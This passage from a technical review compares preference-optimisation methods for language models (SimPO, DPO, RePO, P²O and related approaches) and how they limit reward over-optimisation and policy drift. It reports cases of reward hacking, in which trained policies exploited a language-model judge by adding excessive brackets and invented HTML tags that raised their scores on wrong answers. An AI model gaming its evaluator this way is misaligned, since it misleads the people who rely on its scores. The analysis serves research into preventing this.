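With the 1-billion-parameter model, the SFT version won 30–35% of these comparisons, while well-behaved runs with a KL penalty and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ won about 50–55%. At the same learning rate, every run with an entropy bonus over-optimised, whatever the value of β. Lowering the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷ made training more stable and gave reasonably good summaries.

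The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. None of its entropy runs beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸. Training with a KL penalty gave good results at 20 times that rate over the same number of steps.

The largest model's KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly linearly without an immediate collapse, as the smallest model's did at the low learning rate, rather than simply continuing this trend. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, collapsed at a similar divergence, so policy drift that is safe for one model may be too much for another. Since there was only one run per setting, the middle model's odd result could be due to its size, its reward model or chance.

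A KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability. Çağatan and Akgün show a run with a KL penalty that over-optimised, though it differed from a successful run only in the value of β.

### The missing restoring force

Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, the reference model, while an entropy bonus doesn't. The KL penalty grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. The entropy bonus grows as an answer's probability under the policy shrinks, regardless of what the reference model would have written.

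Suppose the policy samples two 50-token summaries and the reward model gives both a score of 2. One is fluent. The other is odd, and the policy generates it rarely, but still far more often than the reference model would. The table uses illustrative log-probabilities, with β set to 0.05 for the KL penalty and 0.5 for the entropy bonus.

| | Fluent summary | Odd summary |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −50 | −150 |
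| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −250 |
| Reward with the KL penalty | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Reward with the entropy bonus | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The next training step makes the odd summary less likely with the KL penalty, but more likely with the entropy bonus, even though the reward model gave both summaries the same score.

The entropy bonus discourages the policy from writing the odd summary every time, because the bonus for that summary shrinks as it becomes more common. But the bonus pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution over all strings, not back towards the fluent model it started as.

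Two measurements fit the explanation. In successful runs, the entropy bonus fell and then levelled off, while in over-optimised runs it rose. Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy, which shows how much each update changes the policy. These changes stayed bounded with a KL penalty, even in the run that eventually over-optimised, but kept growing with an entropy bonus, despite the much lower learning rate. This growth occurred even in runs that looked healthy early on.

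However, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty differed in strength as well as direction. For a 50-token summary, dividing by length turns an entropy coefficient of 0.5 into 0.01 per nat of log-probability, a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05, and the smallest entropy coefficient is 250 times weaker than the penalty. Some of the entropy runs therefore had almost no regularisation, so part of the contrast may come from the missing KL penalty rather than the entropy bonus.

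### Controls and limits

Setting the entropy coefficient to zero helps to separate these effects. At the low learning rate, the smallest model still won roughly 50% of comparisons without the entropy bonus, so the reward model and small updates could produce the good results there without it.

Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised improbable answers. For the smallest model, the failures disappeared at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, even at the learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that a general instability in the training set-up did not cause them. The win rate at 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained training too little, and values of 0.2 or more stalled it.

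This suggests that rewarding entropy contributed to the failure in the smallest model. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient with a reversed sign gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones led to over-optimisation, the opposite of the pattern in the smallest model. Reversing the sign is therefore not a dependable substitute for a reference model.

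As a last control, Çağatan and Akgün tightened the training algorithm's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. They narrowed this range from 20% to 0.01%, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted further and further and eventually over-optimised. Clipping compares each new policy only with the one just before it, so a long series of permitted changes can still take the policy far from its starting model.

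The study covers one summarisation task and one family of small models, and most of its win rates come from an automated judge. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with a single random seed, although they tried more than 40 settings and the main effects were large. They describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational. The choice of algorithm may also matter, since *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found another online objective more stable than RLOO. The same paper reports that the quality of online training depends critically on the learned reward model.

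Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues partly address whether the result extends to other models and tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model, and compared a tuned KL penalty with no regularisation. Neither setup used an entropy bonus. The table gives win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

| Model size | Before online training | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
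|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The KL penalty helped at every model size, but the largest model still gained about 18 points without it, so removing the penalty doesn't always ruin online training. These scores come from runs that the researchers stopped early based on the training win rate, which prevents some of the damage that longer training could do.

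### Why SimPO survives offline

Despite the online failures, SimPO does well offline. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that this is because two features of offline training serve the same purpose as a reference model. The dataset limits training to answers similar to those the starting model writes, and the target margin γ replaces the margin that a reference model would supply. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model with DPO, the batch averages of the reference margins stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could approximate them.

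This is a hypothesis, because no experiment varied the two features separately to see which one keeps SimPO stable. The argument about γ is weaker, because γ sets no upper limit on the reward margin. Çağatan and Akgün also describe the reference term as usually small and negative. If they mean the reference margin, it works in the opposite direction to γ, which stands for a positive margin. The fixed dataset is a more plausible safeguard, since it prevents the policy from searching for new errors in a reward model.

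Their own offline runs show how limited the protection is. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on the same summarisation task, and at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ it over-optimised at all five values of γ tested, from 0 to 2. The probabilities of the answers fell drastically, and fell further with a larger γ. SimPO did much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Çağatan and Akgün chose the higher rate because it is known to work for DPO. The comparison therefore suggests that a reference model widens the range of safe learning rates, which the earlier experiment with Llama-3-Instruct could not test. However, the comparison used a small model and a single task, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline over-optimisation, and that stability depends on the learning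 rate, the margin and the model's capacity together.

### Repeated rounds of SimPO

Developers can also train in rounds. In each round, the policy generates a batch of answers, a scoring method sorts out which to use as chosen and rejected, and training continues on the new pairs. Direct tests of reference-free objectives in this setup seem to be rare, especially for ORPO.

*SelfCite* (2025) used SimPO to train a model to cite the parts of a text that support its statements, with a reward that takes little compute. After the first round, the researchers generated 2,000 new examples by sampling several answers and selecting by reward, then continued training. They repeated this for three rounds. The first round brought the largest gain, and the later ones still improved the model.

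The result shows that SimPO can train on fresh pairs without collapsing. But three rounds of 2,000 examples are only about a tenth of one pass through UltraFeedback, so they don't test prolonged training. The researchers note that iterative SimPO is still off-policy, because each batch of answers stays fixed while the policy trains on it. They expected a fully online method such as PPO to do better, but did not try one.

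Fresh pairs will probably slow reward drift. In offline training, the same rejected answer returns on every pass through the data, and the loss keeps lowering its probability. If the policy generates the answers in each pair, an answer that has become very improbable rarely appears again, so training stops lowering its probability directly. This limits the margin on old pairs but doesn't prevent policy drift, because each new batch comes from the updated policy.

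DPO has a similar problem if the reference model is also updated. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that errors from noisy preferences then enter the next reference model and can grow over successive rounds.

The policy can drift far from the original model even when every round has a reference model. In the formula for the optimal policy, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(x, y)/β), so if the reward stays the same, i rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(i · r(x, y)/β). Ackermann and colleagues note that this is the optimum of a single round with the penalty reduced to β/i. With β at 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, the odds of the better answer grow by a factor of about 22,000 after one round and about 10¹³ after three.

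Updating the scores can help more than repeating the training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased each round as the retrained reward models approached the gold one, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could be optimised. *SelfCite* started each new round from the model trained in the previous one, so its policy could accumulate changes across rounds.

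### Rewards that a program can check

Recent reinforcement learning on mathematics often drops the KL penalty. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves out the reference model because two models would not fit in memory. The reward in such training comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, which *Structure Over Scale* (2026) says avoids the over-optimisation risk of a learned reward model. This success doesn't carry over directly to implicit rewards. A program can reject a wrong answer however probable the policy makes it. SimPO's implicit reward, however, is the policy's own average log-probability, so it rises whenever the policy comes to favour an answer, right or wrong. SimPO needs an outside judge to label new answers, and the policy can learn to exploit any mistakes the judge makes.

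Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge by training Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. One judge was a rule that checked the final answer, and the other was a small language model that scored answers from 1 to 5 with access to the correct solution. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Judge | Model size | Before training | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
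| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a rule scored the answers, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With a language model as the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to almost zero without the penalty. In runs with this judge and no penalty, models learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised their scores even when the answers were wrong.

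Checkable rewards also have weaknesses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that a faulty checking program is also an imperfect stand-in for the true goal, and training will exploit it. Even a correct program may not reward progress evenly. When Ackermann and colleagues trained on a harder mathematics dataset without regularisation, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

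The closest thing to online SimPO also relies on a checking program. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces ConSPO (Contrastive Sequence-level Policy Optimization), which samples several solutions to a problem and contrasts the correct ones with the incorrect ones. Like SimPO, it scores each solution by its average log-probability A(y) and subtracts a margin. With one correct solution w and one incorrect solution l, its loss is

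−τ log σ( (A(w) − A(l) − m)/τ )

Apart from the multiplier τ, this is SimPO's loss with β equal to 1/τ and γ equal to m/τ, so it uses no reference model. In the experiments, τ was 10 and m rose gradually from 0 to 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 0.1 and a γ of at most 0.001.

ConSPO's β is so small that the gradient hardly shrinks as the margin grows. When the two average log-probabilities differ by 2, the gradient's weight is still 0.45, compared with 0.05 for SimPO with β at 2 and γ at 1. But ConSPO has a stopping rule outside the loss, while SimPO, with its fixed pairs, has no equivalent. ConSPO discards a problem's samples if they are all correct or all incorrect, so a problem the policy always solves no longer affects training.

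On seven mathematics benchmarks, ConSPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 33.5 to 44.4, while GRPO raised it to 40.0. ConSPO also beat GRPO by 2.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 2.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the log-probability scores with GRPO's kind of score lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average by one point, and removing the margin lowered it by 0.3 points.

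Average log-probabilities can therefore work as training scores on fresh answers, at least when a program supplies reliable labels. The researchers tested each model every 100 steps and reported only its best result, so the reported results would not show a decline late in training.

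## Ways to limit the drift without a full reference model

Developers who drop the reference model can still restrain the policy by adding a loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer, no longer pushing a pair apart once its margin is wide enough, setting a different target for each pair, or limiting how far each update moves the policy. Each method restrains one quantity and leaves others free, and some still need a reference model.

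### Supporting the chosen answer

In the earlier three-answer example, the preference loss was the same whether the chosen answer's probability rose to 0.594 or fell to 0.10. Adding an SFT term, −log π(w|x), makes the total loss higher when the probability falls.

| | Probability of chosen answer | Preference loss | SFT term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Chosen answer falls | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
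| Chosen answer rises | 0.594 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The bad outcome now has a higher total loss than the starting policy. But if a developer multiplies the SFT term by less than about 0.62, the bad outcome again has a lower loss than the starting policy, although the good outcome still has the lowest loss of the three.

The SFT term also changes the direction of each training step. In the gradient entanglement example, the chosen answer's log-probability changed by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 units. If the SFT term is s times as strong as the preference push, the change becomes (1 + s) − 1.6, so the log-probability stops falling once s reaches 0.6. The preference push weakens as the margin widens, but the SFT term keeps its weight, so s grows during training.

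Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the SFT term from a cautious version of RLHF. Their objective picks the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels:

maximise over π the minimum over r of: η · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y_b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + label loss of r

Here y is sampled from the policy, y_b is sampled from a baseline policy, and the label loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs. The constant η sets the degree of caution. If the data contain little information about an answer, the minimisation can give it a low reward without fitting the labels much worse, so the policy gains little by making that answer more likely.

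When the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, the policy's part of the problem is ordinary KL-regularised RLHF, which has a known solution. Substituting that solution, as in the derivation of DPO, leaves

DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y_b|x)

If the chosen answers come from the baseline policy, the second part is an SFT term. Liu and colleagues call the result Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They point out that DPO's β changes only how strongly each pair affects training, whereas the SFT term changes the direction of the weight updates.

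The theorem limits how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below that of any comparison policy. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs, and the data only have to cover the comparison policy. However, the bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. The proof also sets both η and β roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight of the SFT term shrinks like 1/N, while CPO fixes it at 1. The theorem therefore supports including an SFT term but gives little guidance on its weight. It also assumes that the set of reward functions behaves like a convex set, which is true of linear reward models but generally not of neural networks of a fixed size.

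The argument is weaker still for reference-free training, because the derivation uses the KL penalty to turn rewards into log-probabilities. Replacing π_ref with a uniform distribution gives CPO's loss with a weight of ηβ on the SFT term, but it makes the bound useless. The bound includes the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference, divided by √N. Suppose answers have 200 tokens, the vocabulary has 128,000 and the comparison policy's entropy is 1 nat per token. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is then about 2,150 nats, which adds 8.8 to the bound for 60,000 pairs, yet no policy can fall short by more than 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A comparison policy 50 nats from an ordinary reference model would add 0.2.

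In tests on two versions of the Zephyr chat model, Liu and colleagues found that RPO reduced the fall in the chosen answers' probability and did better than DPO on chat benchmarks. But when Zhao and colleagues added an SFT term to length-normalised DPO in the RainbowPO experiments, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama-3-70B.

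In the same experiments, the reference-free methods with a built-in SFT term did much worse than SimPO. After one pass over the data, SimPO scored 48.0%, CPO 31.9% and ORPO 22.9%, the same as the untrained model. These losses differ in other ways too, but ORPO also improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed its SFT term. One possible reason is that the chosen answers in the RainbowPO data were the model's own samples, so imitating them teaches the model little.

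In the earlier comparison by Meng and colleagues, ORPO and CPO, which both include the SFT term, mostly kept or improved the starting model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. The term therefore seems to help the model retain other skills but limit its improvement in chat. None of these comparisons adds the term to SimPO itself, so the size of this trade-off for SimPO is uncertain.

As in CPO and ORPO, the SFT term leaves the reward margin unbounded.

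### Stopping the push on a pair

A more direct way to limit the margin is to give the loss a stopping point. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, keep SimPO's average log-probabilities but replace its logistic loss with a ReLU, a function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise:

max(0, γ − (A(w) − A(l)))

ReLU-based Preference Optimization (RePO) has no reference model, SFT term or β. Its γ is a threshold on the gap in average log-probability, and corresponds to γ/β in SimPO. Each pair has a weight of 1 while its gap is below γ and zero once the gap exceeds it. SLiC-HF has a similar cutoff, but applies it to summed log-probabilities.

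SimPO becomes RePO as β grows without limit while the target gap stays fixed. With a target gap of 0.3, a pair whose gap has reached 0.6 has a weight of 0.35 in SimPO with β at 2, 0.05 with β at 10, and zero in RePO. Wu and colleagues found that SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score improved as they raised β from 1 to 10, which fits the idea that an earlier stop helps.

The RePO training runs used several of the datasets from the SimPO experiments. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two rows use pairs that a stronger reward model ranked.

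| Starting model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.9% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better ranking | 33.9% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct, better ranking | 65.1% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.6% |

RePO leads SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points overall and by 0.2 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard. Some of these gaps are within the usual measurement error. But RePO does at least as well as SimPO in every setting, so continuing to push on pairs that are already past the target doesn't seem to improve SimPO's answers. The stopping point alone also can't explain SLiC-HF's poor scores, since RePO has one too.

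In a run with γ at 0.4, 48% of pairs were past the stopping point at step 200 of 467. At step 400, the share was 58%, so more than half the data had no direct effect on the updates.

The same change helped DPO, which keeps its reference model. With a stopping point on the relative margin, DPO's length-controlled score rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama-3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. Its Arena-Hard score on Gemma 2 rose from 58.8% to 64.2%. A variant called RePO++ keeps SimPO's gradual weights below γ and cuts the gradient to zero above it. RePO++ scored higher than plain RePO on Gemma 2 (74.1% versus 73.6%) but lower on Llama-3 (56.1% versus 57.7%).

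A stopping point helps only if the developer sets it low enough. Wu and colleagues tried six values of γ from 0 to 1. As γ increased, the average gap across the training pairs grew, but benchmark scores rose and then fell. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training improved the results, while keeping it close to either end of the range throughout made them worse. The researchers suggest that the model benefits from strong updates early in training and less separation later.

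Even a moderate γ allows large differences in probability between whole answers. For two answers of 200 tokens, an average gap of 0.4 per token makes the chosen answer about 10³⁵ times as probable as the rejected one. RePO also doesn't shrink a gap that updates on other pairs have pushed past γ, and it doesn't limit how far the probabilities of both answers can fall together.

SimPER, another reference-free method, weakens the push gradually. Its loss is

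exp(A(l)) − exp(A(w))

where exp(A) is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The push on each answer is proportional to this mean, so a rejected answer at 0.37 gets a push of 0.37, and one at 0.05 gets a push of only 0.05. Training therefore puts little effort into rejected answers that are already improbable. But the push never reaches zero. If nothing else changes, A(l) keeps falling in proportion to the logarithm of training time, as it does under a logistic loss. Chosen answers with a low probability also get a weak push, although they may need the most support.

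SimPER has no constants to tune apart from the learning rate. But it scored below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings that Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *IRPO*.

### Setting a target for each pair

SimPO and RePO apply the same γ to every pair. Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization (IRPO), the method that Jang and colleagues propose, estimates a separate target for each pair with a discriminator. This is a classifier trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. If d(y) is its estimate of the probability that y is a chosen answer, the loss is

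−log σ( β(S(w) − S(l)) − β(logit d(w) − logit d(l)) ), where logit d = log(d/(1 − d))

Suppose the discriminator gives the chosen answer 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3. The target for the absolute margin is then 2.2 nats. With estimates of 0.55 and 0.45, the target is only 0.4 nats. If the discriminator scores the rejected answer as more typical of chosen answers, the target is negative and training pushes less strongly towards the chosen answer, which offers some protection against a wrong label.

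The discriminator's margin takes the place of DPO's reference margin in the loss, but it contains no information about the starting model. IRPO also still needs a second network. Jang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter discriminator for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, for Mistral, a discriminator as large as the policy.

A length-normalised version of IRPO divides each logit by the length of its answer. For two answers of 200 tokens, the target of 2.2 nats becomes a gap of 0.011 in average log-probability, compared with 0.5 in SimPO when β is 2 and γ is 1. This version is therefore almost the same as SimPO without a target margin, unless the discriminator's estimates are extremely close to 0 or 1.

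AlphaDPO (α-DPO) also sets an adaptive margin, but it brings the reference model back. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores from Jang and colleagues. The number of constants excludes the learning rate.

| Method | Needs a reference model | Constants to tune | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, better ranking | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 1 | 39.0% | 46.6% | 15.1% | 25.4% |
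| SimPO | No | 2 | 43.5% | 50.7% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| SimPER | No | 0 | 37.2% | 41.8% | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| AlphaDPO | Yes | 3 | 40.2% | 52.4% | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| IRPO | No | 1 | 40.0% | 48.3% | 12.9% | 28.1% |
| IRPO, length-normalised | No | 1 | 41.3% | 52.3% | 17.8% | 28.0% |

SimPO's fixed target did best in three of the four settings. AlphaDPO beat it by 1.7 points in the fourth, but on Arena-Hard AlphaDPO's Llama-3-Instruct model won only 23.1% of comparisons, against 33.8% for SimPO. The paper's largest reported gain for IRPO over DPO is 15.4 points, in the raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct. Correcting for length reduces that gain to 2.7 points, so most of it seems to come from longer answers.

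These results don't show that adaptive margins reduce drift, because win rates don't measure distance from the starting model. The losses are also still logistic, so the reward margin can keep growing past the target.

Another option is to vary the scale of the loss instead of its target. Preference Ranking Optimization, described in the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, takes this scale from an external reward model. For a list of two answers, the method reduces to a reference-free logistic loss on average log-probabilities, with β equal to the difference between the answers' reward scores. When the scores differ by 4, the loss initially pushes the answers apart strongly, but the weight on that push falls to 0.05 once the gap in average log-probability reaches 0.74. When the scores differ by only 0.5, the push starts weaker, and its weight does not fall to 0.05 until the gap reaches 5.9.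 Training therefore separates clear pairs quickly but can keep pushing near-ties apart for much longer.

RainbowPO scales each pair by how predictable the tokens in its answers are under the reference model. Adding this factor raised RainbowPO's length-controlled score from 48.5% to 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 63.4% to 63.9% with Llama-3-70B. The factor requires the reference model's predictions only on fixed answers, so a developer can compute it before training.

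Keeping part of the reference margin may also make longer training more useful. RainbowPO mixes that margin with a constant. When Zhao and colleagues extended training from one pass to three, RainbowPO's score rose from 48.1% to 51.7% and DPO's from 38.0% to 43.7%, but SimPO's rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%. Zhao and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. Reward drift could be the cause, but they didn't measure it.

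### Limiting how far the policy moves

Çağatan and Akgün's clipping experiment showed that limiting each update doesn't by itself limit total drift. Suppose a rule lets a chosen answer's probability rise by at most 15% in one round of updates and a rejected answer's probability fall by at most 15%. The absolute margin can then grow by 0.30 nats per round, or 30 nats over 100 rounds. Limiting the total requires a comparison with a fixed point, such as the starting model.

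Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, combine both kinds of limit. Their method, P²O, has three ingredients for each answer y:

- h(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is DPO's implicit reward
- ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is a copy of the policy from the start of the current round
- clip ρ(y), which is ρ(y) restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε

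The unclipped margin is ρ(w)h(w) − ρ(l)h(l), and the clipped margin uses the restricted ratios. The loss takes the smaller of the two and adds a KL penalty:

−log σ( min(unclipped margin, clipped margin) ) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clipping is meant to limit each round's changes, and the KL penalty is meant to limit total drift. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clipping alone lets the implicit rewards grow without limit. P²O keeps the reference model in both h and the KL penalty, so it adds to DPO rather than replacing the reference model.

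The clipping in this formula is also weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They say an answer that has moved too far contributes no gradient, but h also depends on the current policy. When ρ(w) reaches its limit, the clipped term becomes (1 + ε)h(w), and training can still increase it by raising the chosen answer's probability. The clipping also applies only to answers in the dataset, so their bound on how far each round moves the policy also requires assuming that every other answer's ratio stays in the same range.

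The experiments are small, with 400 training pairs, 100 test pairs and models of up to 1 billion parameters. On dialogues about helpfulness, GPT-2 ended with a KL divergence per token of 0.87 under P²O and 1.13 under DPO. It ranked 54.7% of test pairs correctly with P²O and 56.0% with DPO, a difference smaller than the standard error of about five points. P²O did worse on a reasoning dataset, where GPT-2 Medium ranked 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 77% under DPO.

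Removing parts of P²O on GPT-2 gave the following results.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Full P²O | 56% | 0.79 |
| Without the KL penalty | 59% | 0.92 |
| Without clipping | 48% | 60.9 |

Liu and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that clipping is essential and that a KL penalty alone can't prevent reward hacking. P²O without clipping differs from DPO with a KL penalty because it still multiplies each implicit reward by ρ, which grows exponentially as an answer's log-probability rises. Ordinary DPO, with neither clipping nor a penalty, reached a divergence of only 1.13 in their main comparison. Even with clipping, training collapsed and the divergence rose above 60 when they took five training steps per batch instead of three.

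Another partial limit is to update the reference model during training, as in TR-DPO, which Zhao and colleagues mention but did not test. Suppose DPO with β at 0.1 has reached a relative margin of 30 nats on a pair, so the gradient weight is 0.05. If the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy, the relative margin returns to zero, the weight rises to 0.5, and the margin starts to grow quickly again. This helps when the original reference model was keeping the policy from fully learning a correct label, but, as in iterative DPO, it weakens the constraint to stay near the starting model. Gradual updates have the same effect.

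In online training, resetting the reference model can improve the policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved summaries of forum posts. They attribute the improvement to training reaching flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the weights change the reward only a little and where the reward model was more accurate.

They then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on steepness:

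maximise J − κ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the average reward from the reward model or judge, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a small step away gives an estimate of the penalty's effect, and takes one extra gradient calculation. In the paper's experiments, this penalty worked better than a KL penalty for both general instructions and mathematics.

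The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes that answers vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers. Neither assumption strictly holds for text. The theory also doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong. The penalty guards against one cause of harmful drift, but it doesn't limit how far the trained model can move from the starting model.

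A penalty on the size of the gradient would probably not restrain the margin in SimPO. SimPO's gradient shrinks as the margin widens, so widening it further could reduce the penalty.

### What a practitioner can monitor

Every remedy leaves something unbounded, so developers also need to measure how training changes the model. Wu and colleagues propose tracking the average reward margin in each batch, which takes little compute, in place of KL divergence. They found that RePO's win rates followed the over-optimisation curve from RLHF, d · (a − b · log d), with d as this margin rather than the square root of the KL divergence.

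That makes the margin useful for comparing RePO runs on the same model with different values of γ. But the margin isn't a general measure of harm, because a policy can reach the same margin in very different ways. The table illustrates three ways the gap can grow from 0.2 to 1.0.

| | A(w) | A(l) | Gap | Typical token probability in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 45% |
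| Chosen answer rises | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 61% |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Both answers fall | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 14% |

Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately distinguishes these cases and adds almost no computation, since training already computes both. Held-out pairs are more informative than training pairs, which the model may have memorised. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is a reason to investigate, but not to stop training immediately, since the win rate may still be improving.

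The log-probabilities of fixed answers show when those answers lose probability, but not which answers gain it. To investigate that, a developer can sample new answers from the policy at each checkpoint and average log π(y|x) − log π_start(y|x) over them, where π_start is the starting model. This average estimates the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on text the policy writes. Dividing it by the number of tokens makes models with different answer lengths comparable.

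Measuring divergence from the starting model at checkpoints requires loading that model only for the measurement, so it can stay on disk during training steps. One pass over 60,000 pairs with DPO takes about 120,000 evaluations by the reference model, while scoring 250 new answers at each of ten checkpoints takes 2,500, or about 2% as many. Generating the answers takes some additional compute. Reading a sample of them can also reveal repetition, missing endings or a change in refusals, which a single divergence figure doesn't identify.

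KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from damage, because a policy has to move away from its starting model to improve. Developers need task scores to tell the two apart, and these should cover skills other than chat. For example, mathematics scores fell in the SimPO run on Llama-3-Instruct that scored best on chat.

In online training, the size of the gradient can also be a warning sign. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew sharply as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. Gradient size is less useful as a warning in offline SimPO, because a widening margin shrinks the gradient whether or not the answers are getting worse.

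The timing of these checks also matters, because quality can peak well before the end of a single pass over the training data. Saving checkpoints throughout the run lets a developer return to a version from before the decline.
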